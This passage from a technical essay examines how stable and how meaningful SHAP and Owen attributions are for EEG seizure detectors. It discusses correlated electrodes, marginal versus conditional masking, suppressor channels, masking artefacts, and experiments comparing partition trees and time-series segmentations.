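Their Example 3.2 needs no strange models. Inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ both record a signal with standard deviation 1, and each adds its own noise with standard deviation $\delta$. (The paper's notation suggests that $\delta$ is a variance, but its results require a standard deviation.) A third input, $x_3$, is independent of both. The target is $x_1+x_2+x_3$, and for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 the model

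$$f_\alpha(x)=(1+\alpha)x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2+x_3$$

predicts it well.

The outputs of the models $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $2x_1+x_3$ differ by $x_1-x_2$, which is typically about 0.014 when $\delta=0.01$. In a linear model, an input's marginal attribution is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Moving from the first model to the second therefore changes the attribution of $x_2$ from $x_2$ to zero and doubles that of $x_1$. Both attributions typically change by 1, about 70 times the change in the output. With $\delta=0.001$, the ratio would be about 700.

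For a recording with $x_1=1.00$ and $x_2=1.01$, the attributions are:

| Model | Marginal, $x_1$ | Marginal, $x_2$ | Conditional, $x_1$ | Conditional, $x_2$ | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2+x_3$ | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.995 | 1.015 | 2.01 |
| $2x_1+x_3$ | 2.00 | 0 | 0.990 | 1.010 | 2.00 |

The pair's total barely changes under either kind of attribution. The conditional credits also barely change, but $x_2$ receives a credit of 1.010 in the second model, which doesn't use it.

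Partition SHAP with marginal masking has the same problem. Owen and Shapley values are equal for linear models, so placing $x_1$ and $x_2$ in one block does not change how credit is split between them. If the evaluation budget ran out before the software split the pair, each input would get half of the total, 1.005 under one model and 1.00 under the other. The attributions would look very stable, but the one for $x_2$ in the second model would be wrong.

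Correlated inputs also make rankings unreliable. The models $2x_1+x_3$ and $2x_2+x_3$ typically differ by only 0.028, although only the first uses $x_1$ and only the second uses $x_2$. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can at once match every model's attributions, stay the same for all the models and order every pair of inputs. The proof takes two lines, because a ranking that matches one model contradicts the other. The paper proposes allowing ties and averaging attributions over many good models, which ranks interchangeable inputs as tied.

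Real electrodes are much less alike than $x_1$ and $x_2$. For linear models of two inputs with standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$, one input's marginal credit can change by at most $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the distance between the models. Some correlations for EEG put this in proportion:

| Pair of inputs | Correlation | Largest change in credit per unit of distance between models |
|---|---|---|
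| Electrodes 35.4 mm apart (median) | 0.43 | 1.1 |
| Electrodes 8.6 mm apart (median) | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| Adjacent samples of a pure 10-cycle rhythm | 0.97 | 4.1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ in Example 3.2 | 0.9999 | 71 |

Correlation between two electrodes seems fairly harmless here, but it can matter more in a detector, which receives many channels at once. With many inputs, $\rho^2$ in the formula becomes the share of an input's variance that a weighted sum of all the other inputs can reproduce. One electrode among 23 can be far more predictable from the other 22 together than from its nearest neighbour alone.

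That share is exactly 1, for example, after an analyst subtracts the average of all electrodes from each one, because the channels then sum to zero at every instant. Adding five times that sum to a detector's output changes nothing on any real recording, but it adds five times each channel's voltage, measured from its mean, to that channel's marginal attribution. The same thing happens when two chains of electrodes start at the same front electrode and end at the same back electrode, because the voltage differences along both chains have the same sum. A penalty on large weights may steer training towards one solution, but the others fit the recordings equally well.

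### When group totals are safe

Example 3.2 is another reason to report the pair's total, and Miroshnikov and colleagues proved a general condition under which this works. If the groups of inputs are statistically independent of each other and the explainer masks only whole groups, marginal and conditional attributions are equal, because stand-ins drawn without regard to the remaining inputs have the same distribution as stand-ins drawn to fit them. The bound for conditional attributions then applies to both.

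Owen values extend this to individual inputs, because the credits of a group's members always add up to the credit the group would get as a single player. For trees, the paper proves the result level by level. If the blocks at one level are independent, the marginal and conditional totals are equal and stable for those blocks and for all larger blocks above them.

Ordinary Shapley values lack this property. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proposed computing Shapley values for single inputs and adding them up over groups of dependent inputs. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that independence between groups is not enough to make the marginal and conditional sums agree. The model must also be a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Their counterexample is the model $x_2x_3$, where $x_1$ is correlated with $x_2$ but unused,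 and $x_3$ is independent of both. If $x_1$ is nearly a copy of $x_2$, the marginal Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to half of the product, while their conditional values add up to a third. The pair's Owen values add up to half of the product in both the marginal and conditional cases.

The guarantee covers an input only if it is the only member of its group or if the group's members are independent of each other. Inputs are usually grouped because they depend on each other, and the guarantee does not cover individual inputs in such groups.

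### Whether brain recordings have independent groups

EEG channels do not form strictly independent groups. Volume conduction and a common reference link channels over long distances, so very few separate blocks fit on a human head. Splitting the window in time does not produce independent groups either, because the samples on either side of each cut are only 4 milliseconds apart.

Independence also requires more than zero correlation. A seizure can raise the amplitude on both sides of the head at once, so a large signal on the left would make a large one on the right more likely, even if the two signals were uncorrelated. A training set that mixes seizure and non-seizure windows contains this dependence because the amplitude on both sides varies with the state that the detector has to recognise.

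Two samples of a rhythm can also be dependent but uncorrelated. In a steady rhythm of 10 cycles per second with random phase, samples 25 milliseconds apart are a quarter of a cycle apart and have zero correlation. Plotted against each other, they form a circle, so knowing one leaves only two possible values for the other. Miroshnikov and colleagues tested tree-building on seven variables, two of which formed a noisy circle of this kind. A tree based on the maximal information coefficient, a measure that also detects curved relationships, recovered the three independent groups they had built in. A tree based on correlation put the two circle variables in different groups and, at the same threshold, joined only one pair of the seven variables. SHAP's default, correlation distance, could likewise put dependent EEG samples in different groups.

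The theory is still useful when features are only partially dependent. For block totals, the distance between models only has to count mixed inputs that exchange whole blocks between recordings. Merging blocks removes some of these mixed inputs and adds none. The theory therefore gives stronger support for the stability of a channel's total than of a single voltage's attribution, and stronger support still for a region's total. But no theorem quantifies the remaining instability for EEG, so it has to be measured for each detector and tree.

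Another option is to change the inputs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) suggest rewriting a model in terms of underlying independent factors, for which marginal and conditional attributions would be the same. EEG researchers already use independent component analysis to separate a recording into signals that are as independent as possible. The components are still not perfectly independent, and attributions to them do not show how much each electrode contributed.

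### The dispute over marginal and conditional attribution

Many researchers don't think conditional attributions are the obvious choice, even though they are stable and marginal ones may not be. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still treats the choice between the two as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. Papers on the subject usually call marginal attribution "interventional" and conditional attribution "observational".

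The argument for marginal attribution is causal. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish a real-world feature from the number given to the model as input. A programmer can change the input for one electrode and leave its neighbour's unchanged, even though a brain cannot change the voltage at one electrode alone. Janzing and colleagues show that marginal masking computes exactly the average output after such an intervention. The causal relations inside the brain do not matter, because the only relation in question is the one between the model's inputs and its output.

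One example is a model with two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model returns the first input and never uses the second. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Marginal attribution assigns all 0.5 to the first input. Conditional attribution assigns 0.25 to each, because learning the second input reveals the first.

Aas and colleagues instead define the value of a set of inputs as the model's expected output given only those inputs. Under this definition, the conditional version is correct and the marginal version is an approximation that assumes the inputs are independent. They warn that this approximation can be very wrong when inputs are correlated, even for a linear model. But they measure the error against the conditional values, so the warning won't persuade anyone who rejects their definition. A better argument for the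 conditional version is that marginal masking tests the model on inputs it will never receive.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between marginal and conditional attributions a catch-22. As a problem with marginal attributions, it cites work by Slack and others, who deliberately built models that discriminate on real data but behave fairly on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates. The attributions made these models look fair.

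Conditional attributions depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose inputs A and B each add nothing alone but add 1 together, so each gets 1/2. Listing an exact copy of B as a third input raises A's credit to 2/3 and leaves B and its copy with 1/6 each, although the model's outputs on real data are the same. An EEG file that contains one channel twice would have this effect on the other channels. A feature tree can prevent this by putting B and its copy in one block, which keeps the Owen value of A at 1/2.

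Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose, and tested this on two tasks. In one, they trained a model to predict loan default, then moved each applicant's features to their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when features were ranked by marginal attribution. This was close to guaranteed, because for a linear model the marginal attribution is the change in the prediction from moving a feature to its average. The test still shows that conditional attributions can lead an applicant to change a feature the model doesn't use.

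In a biological example, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated set and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attributions. But marginal attributions did about as well once the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

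Janzing and colleagues have the stronger case on what a model relies on. In Example 3.2, the model $2x_1+x_3$ does not rely on $x_2$, and the marginal attributions correctly reflect this. The models differ, and conditional attributions are stable partly because they omit that difference. But the critics are right that a marginal attribution can reflect a response that no patient's recording would trigger. A neurologist cannot learn from either number alone how a detector uses two similar electrodes on real recordings.

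### The difficulty of estimating conditional values

Anyone who prefers conditional attribution has to estimate it. Kumar and colleagues point out that exact Shapley values for $d$ inputs require $2^d$ different distributions. Partition SHAP would need far fewer, since 396 masks are enough to complete a balanced tree over 23 channels. But each mask still requires generating realistic replacements for hundreds or thousands of voltages, given all the others.

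Chen and colleagues made the problem manageable by assuming that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, which is fully determined by its means and covariances. A window of 11,776 voltages has about 69 million distinct variances and covariances. In their simulations, the estimates also converged more slowly when the inputs were more strongly correlated, which is when the choice of attribution matters most.

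*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) finds that fitting a separate regression for each set of inputs is infeasible in high dimensions. According to the study, neural networks that handle all sets at once remain usable but are likely to lose accuracy too, and it suggests grouping the inputs. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) presents a newer estimator based on copulas, which describe how variables depend on each other separately from how each one varies alone.

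Estimation error also weakens the stability theorem's guarantee, because the theorem covers exact conditional values. A poorly fitted network may generate replacement values as unrealistic as those from marginal masking.

### Bounds for altered models and noisy inputs

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derived bounds that hold for each single explanation instead of on average. If the outputs of two models never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, their lists of $d$ Shapley attributions satisfy

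$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(g,x)\|\le 2\sqrt d\;\varepsilon,$$

where the left side is the ordinary length of the list of differences. Each attribution is an average of differences between two outputs. Each output changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so each attribution changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, and $d$ such changes have a combined length of at most $2\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$. With 23 channels and $\varepsilon=0.01$, no channel's attribution can move by more than 0.02.

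For conditional attribution, $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference on inputs that can occur, and for marginal attribution or a fixed baseline, it is the largest on any input. The proof uses only the differences on the masked inputs that the explainer evaluates. Someone who has compressed a detector to fit a portable device can therefore get a usable $\varepsilon$ by running both versions on those inputs, but not by comparing them on real recordings alone.

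Lin and colleagues also bound the effect of a small change in the recording, from $x$ to $x'$:

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\|\le 2\sqrt d\;K\,\|x-x'\|.$$

For marginal attribution or a fixed baseline, $K$ equals $L$, the model's steepest slope. For conditional attribution it is $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible output and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the masked inputs can change with the kept ones. $M$ grows with correlation. For two jointly normal inputs, the paper's formula gives $M\approx0.8$ at a correlation of 0.66, 2.9 at 0.97 and 50 at 0.9999. Strong correlation therefore weakens the guarantee that conditional attributions have against noise in the recording, even though it is the reason to want them when comparing models.

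Attributions with a weaker guarantee are not necessarily less stable. In Example 3.2, the conditional credit of $x_2$ never changes by more than about 1.5 times the change in $x_2$, however similar the two inputs are. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often far too loose. For raw EEG, the bounds are almost uninformative. If every one of 11,776 voltages shifts by a small amount $s$, the marginal bound allows the list of attributions to change by up to 23,552 times $Ls$. The finding that smoother models have steadier attributions is more useful. In their experiments, networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights gave attributions that changed less when the researchers perturbed the inputs.

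The factor $2\sqrt d$ holds for any method whose attributions stay between an input's smallest and largest effect, including Owen values. The result does not cover Partition SHAP when the budget runs out, because sharing credit equally can give an input an attribution outside that range.

When the software stops early, a small change in one channel's effect can cause a large change in another channel's attribution. Suppose a detector adds up the effects of four channels, which are 0.30 for A, −0.10 for B, 0.201 for C and 0 for D, and the tree pairs A with B and C with D. The budget allows the software to split only one pair, and it chooses the pair with the larger total. It therefore splits C and D and divides the 0.20 total for A and B equally, so A gets 0.10. If a little noise lowers C's effect to 0.199, the software splits A and B instead, and A's attribution rises to 0.30.

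## Why a stable attribution need not show what a model relies on

Suppose a seizure detector's attributions pass every stability test, and the analyst concludes that the detector relies on the top-ranked channel. If the software finishes evaluating the partition tree, a nonzero marginal attribution shows that masking the channel changed the output in at least one context, because a channel that never affects the output gets zero. If the evaluation budget runs out first, the attribution may not show even this, because a channel can receive an equal share of its neighbour's credit. Either way, the analyst does not learn how the output responds to the channel, whether a real recording could trigger the response, or whether the channel contains any information about seizures.

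### Three detectors with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution can show how a model's output responds when one input changes a little. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a detector uses only the amplitude of one channel. The amplitude is 20 microvolts in the recording under explanation, 10 in half of the baseline recordings and 40 in the other half. Here are the outputs of three possible detectors:

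| Amplitude (microvolts) | 10 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising detector | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Falling detector | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Flat detector | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All three detectors output 0.60 for this recording and average 0.30 over the baseline, so the amplitude always gets an attribution of 0.30. But slightly increasing the amplitude raises one detector's output, lowers another's and leaves the third's unchanged. A different tree or a larger budget would not distinguish the detectors, because every mask either keeps the amplitude, which gives 0.60, or replaces it, which gives 0.30. Partition SHAP therefore receives the same numbers from all three.

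The theorem generalises this example to all attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP and marginal Owen values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional attribution but leave the proof to future work.

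The user has to decide between two behaviours near the input's current value, such as "the output rises" and "the output stays flat", using any rule based on the attributions alone. Let the sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of a correct verdict over all models with one behaviour, and the specificity its lowest chance over all models with the other. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

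Tossing a coin already achieves a sum of 1.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that some baseline values lie outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave as specified near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks can represent such functions, but linear models cannot. For a linear model, marginal attributions reveal the slope unless the input equals its baseline average.

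*The Attribution Impossibility* concerns disagreement between equally good models, but this theorem applies even to a single model whose attributions never change. The theorem also extends to groups of inputs. In the example, any block that contains the amplitude has an attribution of 0.30 in all three detectors, so reporting larger blocks does not help.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce the falling detector, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied random curves and trained networks. For curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. (The proof needs a baseline with mean zero, a condition the proposition omits.) These curves are still artificial, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets,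 five of tables and three of images. They moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether its attribution predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Methods that examine the model only near the input, such as its gradient, did much better on some tables but also failed on images.

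The image experiments probably used Partition SHAP, because the researchers ran SHAP's general explainer with a masker that hides groups of pixels. They scored single pixels, but if they kept the default evaluation budget, most of each pixel's attribution was an equal share of the credit for a block of pixels. In that case, the results may be poor partly because the method stopped before dividing the blocks into single pixels.

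The attribution of 0.30 correctly measures how far the output at 20 microvolts exceeds the baseline average, but people go wrong when they take it to measure something else. They can misread an attribution of zero in the same way. If a detector outputs 0.40 at 10 microvolts, 0.60 at 20 and 0.80 at 40, the amplitude gets an attribution of zero at 20 microvolts, even though the output doubles between 10 and 40. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

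### Changing the input directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. Two runs, at 18 and 22 microvolts, are enough to tell the three detectors apart.

They also analyse a general test of whether any change of up to $\delta$ can raise the output by at least $\varepsilon$. The test tries $n$ random changes and looks for an effect. It never reports an effect for a model that has none. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of input, the test finds a real effect with probability

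$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change independently, and for ten inputs the paper puts it at roughly 20,000. One EEG channel in a two-second window has 512 voltages, so nobody can test every possible change to it. The analyst has to choose one, such as reducing the channel's amplitude by 10% or swapping in the same channel from a seizure-free window. A few runs per recording are then enough, but the result applies only to that change.

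### Channels that cancel noise

A direct test can show that a detector relies on a channel, but the channel may still tell us nothing about seizures. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two channels. Channel 1 records a brain signal $s$ plus noise $d$, such as a heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the noise. The best model subtracts one from the other:

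$$x_1-x_2=(s+d)-d=s.$$

Channel 2 is a suppressor variable, an input that carries no information about the target but helps the model cancel noise in another input.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the attributions in such cases. Suppose the signal and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 and 9. The marginal attributions are then:

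| | Attribution | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | $s+d$ | 2.5 |
| Channel 2 | $-d$ | 2.4 |
| Both channels as one block | $s$ | 0.8 |

A bar chart would show the two channels as almost equally important. In a single recording where the signal is 1 and the noise is −3, channel 1 gets −2 and channel 2 gets +3, so the only channel with any signal seems to lower the prediction. Conditional attribution also assigns importance to the noise channel, with mean absolute values of 0.45 for channel 1 and 0.38 for channel 2.

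These attributions would be very stable because the best linear model is unique, so well-trained linear models agree on it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that an explainer may consistently highlight a suppressor for this reason, and that users may then conclude that the suppressor carries information about the target.

The model does rely on channel 2. If we replace that channel with channel 2 from another recording, the correlation between the output and the signal drops from 1 to 0.23. Tests that remove inputs and measure the loss of accuracy would therefore confirm the attribution. But channel 2 alone gives no information about the signal and becomes informative only alongside channel 1. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this as collider bias. Channel 1 has two causes, so once channel 1 is known, knowing one cause helps to infer the other.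 For example, if channel 1 reads 4, a reading of 4 on channel 2 means that there is no signal, and a reading of 2 means that the signal is 2.

Haufe and colleagues (2026) argue that such cases put in doubt what it means for a model to "use" a feature, because the output is statistically independent of channel 2. The output still depends on channel 2's value, however. If the patient's heart beats harder, both channels change and the output stays the same, but if a technician alters only the numbers for channel 2, the output changes. The detector therefore relies on channel 2 but does not respond to heartbeats.

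A suppressor can even receive the largest attribution. Suppose two electrodes record the signal plus the same noise, and a third records only that noise. A detector that averages the first two and subtracts the third recovers the signal exactly. The mean absolute attribution is 1.3 for each of the first two electrodes and 2.4 for the third. Volume conduction makes this arrangement plausible because it spreads one brain signal over many electrodes, which divides the credit for that signal among them.

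A period of time can also be a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that compares brain activity before and after a stimulus. It may put a large weight on the earlier period just to subtract the background level, and a reader could wrongly infer that the brain responded before the stimulus. The epilepsy classifier described earlier might likewise have used its two heart-signal channels to remove heartbeats from the EEG. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields.

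For linear models, Haufe and colleagues find which channels contain the extracted signal by calculating the covariance between each channel and the model's output. In the two-channel case, this gives 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this method to magnetic recordings of brain activity because its decoder's raw weights can be nonzero for sources that only cancel noise. The covariances cannot replace attributions, though, because the zero for channel 2 does not show that the model would fail without that channel.

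Nonlinear models need more work. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, studied a target that depends on whether two signals have the same sign. Noise contaminates both signals, and a third input records only the noise. Kernel SHAP gave this third input substantial importance. Their method, PatternLocal, reduced its importance almost to zero by checking how each input varies with a local approximation of the model across similar training examples. PatternLocal needs enough similar examples and assumes that the same input means roughly the same thing in each. Raw EEG often violates this assumption because a rhythm can be at any point in its cycle when a window begins.

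### What grouping repairs and what it hides

Putting the two channels in one block removes the noise from the chart. Their total attribution is $s$, exactly what the model extracts, and its mean absolute value is 0.8. The analyst has to add the two attributions within each recording before taking absolute values, because adding the two bars in the chart gives 4.9, about six times too much.

The block total does not show how the model obtains the signal. A model that used only a single clean channel would get the same total of 0.8, but it would keep working if the noise electrode came loose, while the subtracting model would output mostly noise. The total also does not show which channel contains the signal. Haufe and colleagues point out that nonzero weights on both channels show only that the signal is present in at least one of them.

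If Partition SHAP splits the block, the two channels again get values of 2.5 and 2.4. If the budget runs out before the split, each channel gets a mean absolute value of 0.4. The chart then looks more reasonable but wrongly suggests that both channels contribute signal.

Grouping also requires the analyst to know which channels the noise reaches. If the tree puts channel 2 in a block with an unrelated channel that the model does not use, that block gets an attribution of 2.4. A heartbeat or a common reference can reach every electrode, so the only block that contains all the noise may be the whole head. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for grouped attributions. Its solution requires a new kind of network that learns its own groups, so it does not help someone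 who has to explain an existing detector.

### Recordings that only the explainer creates

Masking can produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data, and the model's output on them may have little to do with how it processes real recordings. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to predict "dog" when an image contains many random black pixels. If masking turns pixels black, this tendency affects the explanation of every dog picture.

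In EEG, the edges of a masked block can cause the same problem. Suppose a detector outputs 0.90 if the voltage jumps upward and 0.10 otherwise. The recording being explained stays at 50 microvolts, the baseline is zero, and the tree splits the window in half.

| Half kept | Input to the detector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Flat at 0 | 0.10 |
| First | Drop from 50 to 0 | 0.10 |
| Second | Jump from 0 to 50 | 0.90 |
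| Both | Flat at 50 | 0.10 |

The first half gets an attribution of −0.40 and the second half gets +0.40, even though the two halves of the recording are identical and there is no jump between them. The explainer created the jump by joining real voltages to zeros. If the recording equipment filters out sudden jumps, the detector will never show this response in use, but the response will affect the attributions in every repeated run. The total for the whole window is correctly zero. A baseline of 50 microvolts would have removed the problem.

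*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) suggests detecting the problem by measuring how far masking shifts the model's predictions overall. If a detector reports seizures in 20% of unmasked windows and in 70% of randomly masked ones, it is probably reacting to the masking. A fall to 5% would be harder to interpret, because masking also removes signs of seizures.

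More realistic stand-ins would reduce the problem but, as with conditional attribution, they are hard to produce. Unrealistic inputs can also mislead anyone checking an attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes work by Hooker and colleagues, who found that an attribution can seem to pass an input-removal test only because the model fails on the damaged inputs. Direct tests of reliance therefore need realistic changes too. For example, a flat channel is a good test of what happens when an electrode comes loose, but it doesn't reliably show how the detector uses that channel in an intact recording.

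## Experiments that change the tree, the segments or the baseline

Small invented examples show that changing the tree or baseline can move credit from one channel to another, but they don't show how often this happens with trained models. The experiments on this question mostly use photographs or short time series, and they tend to score the quality of each explanation rather than check whether two settings give similar explanations.

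### Fitting the tree to the image

Rashid and colleagues compared two trees for explaining image models. SHAP's standard tree repeatedly halves rectangles, regardless of what is in the picture. The other tree is built from single pixels by merging neighbouring regions until one region covers the whole image. Each step merges the pair with the smallest product of squared colour range, area and square root of the perimeter. Patches of one colour therefore tend to stay together, and the area term keeps the tree roughly balanced.

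In seven experiments, each with a few hundred images, they ran both trees with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations and computed four scores. The insertion score is the model's average output as pixels are added to a masked image, highest attributions first. The deletion score is the average output as pixels are removed in the same order, so lower is better. The two overlap scores take the area shared by the top-ranked pixels and the object's known outline, and divide it by the total area the two cover together. One averages this ratio over all cut-offs for "top-ranked", and the other uses the best cut-off.

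The fitted tree did better on deletion and overlap in almost every case. The insertion results were less clear, because the fixed tree scored higher for a standard ImageNet classifier, for an object detector and, at the two larger budgets, for a model that recognises facial attributes.

The most informative experiment used an artificial model whose output is the share of the object's pixels that remain unmasked. Because this model is linear, every tree would give the same result if run to completion, with equal credit for all object pixels and none for the background. Any difference between the trees must therefore come from stopping early. The fitted tree scored better at every budget. When the researchers varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 in steps of 100, the fixed tree needed a much larger budget to reach similar scores.

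The same thing would happen with a recording. Suppose a detector adds up equal contributions from samples 193 to 320 of a 512-sample window, for a total of 1. With four evaluations, a tree that halves the window gives each half 0.5 and spreads it evenly, so every sample gets the same attribution. A tree whose first split separates those 128 samples from the rest gives the correct attributions with the same four evaluations.

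The overlap scores are harder to interpret for trained models because a classifier may recognise a ship partly by the water around it. An accurate explanation would then include the water and score lower. For a vision transformer, the facial attributes and a set of factory defects, the fitted tree's peak overlap was higher with 100 evaluations than with 500 or 1,000. Larger budgets generally bring attributions closer to the exact Owen values, so the higher overlap seems to reflect something other than closeness to those values, perhaps the smooth patches that equal sharing produces.

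The similarity measure used to fit the tree also affects how well the tree finds objects. On 100 images with a budget of 100, ignoring the perimeter reduced average overlap by 2.65% and peak overlap by 3.78%. Ignoring colour, which produces compact regions without regard to what they contain, reduced the same overlaps by 12.61% and 24.40%.

The researchers also asked 20 graduate students to rank four explanations of each of four images by how much they helped in understanding the prediction:

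| Method | Ranked first | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted tree | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Fixed tree | 6% | 3.24 |

GradCAM uses a network's internal signals, and LIME fits a simple model to the outputs on masked images. The difference between the two trees was statistically significant (p = 0.00008), but the fitted tree's leads over GradCAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not. The students said they liked the crisp, uncluttered maps, but they couldn't tell which map was accurate, so the study is evidence about readability.

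None of these scores measures setting stability directly. Two trees can score equally well and still disagree about a channel. For example, the earlier detector needs channel C together with A or B. A and B get equal credit when the tree pairs them, but B gets none when the tree pairs A with C. Under both trees, the detector fires once the two top-ranked channels are inserted, however the tie between A and B is broken, and stops firing once the top-ranked channel is deleted. The two trees therefore get identical insertion and deletion scores.

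Comparing totals doesn't help either, because the efficiency property requires both trees to give the same total. In *Shap-BPT v/s Shap-AA on ImagNet dataset using ResNet50 model*, a worked example from the software that accompanies the ShapBPT study, that total is 6.48 for a flamingo photograph. Rashid and colleagues write on their conference poster that the result "strongly depends" on the chosen hierarchy.

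### Whether a tree must satisfy a condition

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that a valid tree must be consistent with the model's predictions. If the model detects a dog in a small block, it must also detect a dog in every larger block that contains it. SHAP's rectangles can violate this condition, for example when a larger rectangle adds so much background that the model no longer detects the dog.

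The paper's method, O-Shap, first cuts the image along detected edges. It then runs the model on each segment alone and merges neighbouring segments with similar outputs. The paper gives a proof that the resulting tree satisfies the condition, but the proof assumes that the output for a merged block is the average of the outputs for its parts, which need not be true of a neural network. For example, a detector of one-sided seizures might output 0.90 for the left half of the head alone, 0.90 for the right half alone and 0.10 for both together. O-Shap would merge the halves because their outputs match, and the merged block would violate the condition.

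The condition also does not determine which tree to use. If keeping more inputs never lowers a model's output, every tree satisfies the condition. The detector that needs C together with A or B is such a model, yet different trees assign its inputs different credits. So the condition may help produce readable maps, but an analyst cannot use it to decide which attribution to believe. Building the tree from the model's outputs also complicates stability tests, because retraining the model can change the tree.

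Zhou, Xiao and Weng tested O-Shap on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 classifier. O-Shap's mean overlap with the object was 0.3375, compared with 0.2780 for SHAP, but on a score based on bounding boxes O-Shap got 0.4707 and SHAP got 0.6149. They describe this SHAP baseline as having no segmentation, so the numbers do not isolate the effect of the tree. They compared O-Shap with SHAP's rectangles and another common segmentation only in example heatmaps.

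They also ran a test on a table of census data, and took it as a strength of O-Shap that its attributions were correlated in much the same way as the features. This test is doubtful because if a model uses only one of two correlated features, only that feature should get credit.

### Cutting a time series into segments

Time series have no visible objects to mark where one segment ends and the next begins, so several algorithms have been developed to choose the boundaries. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight. One cuts the series into equal lengths, and the other seven look for places where the signal changes, such as a shift in its average or the end of a repeating pattern.

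They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Channels | Samples per channel |
|---|---|---|
| Hand position while drawing or pointing a gun | 1 | 150 |
| Accelerometer readings of hand gestures | 3 | 315 |
| Eye movements, from electrodes around the left eye | 2 | 1,250 |
| Brightness of stars | 1 | 4,767 |
| Body positions during a weightlifting exercise | 8 | 161 |

For each dataset they trained four classifiers: a ResNet neural network, a random forest, and two specialised methods called MiniRocket and QUANT. The explainer treated each segment as one player and estimated ordinary Shapley values by sampling. It used no feature tree, so the study is about the choice of segments at a single level.

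In most combinations of dataset and classifier, the quality scores barely changed with the segmentation or the baseline. Equal-length segments scored about as well as those from the other methods or better, and took almost no computation. The main reason segmentation mattered so little is that the other methods often produced similar segments. The star data were an exception, because three of the algorithms cut them into a mixture of very long and very short pieces.

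Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method. This is plausible, because a segment longer than the relevant event dilutes it. However, their plots compare methods and baselines, and none varies only the number of segments. Anyone who relies on this conclusion for EEG should try several segment lengths.

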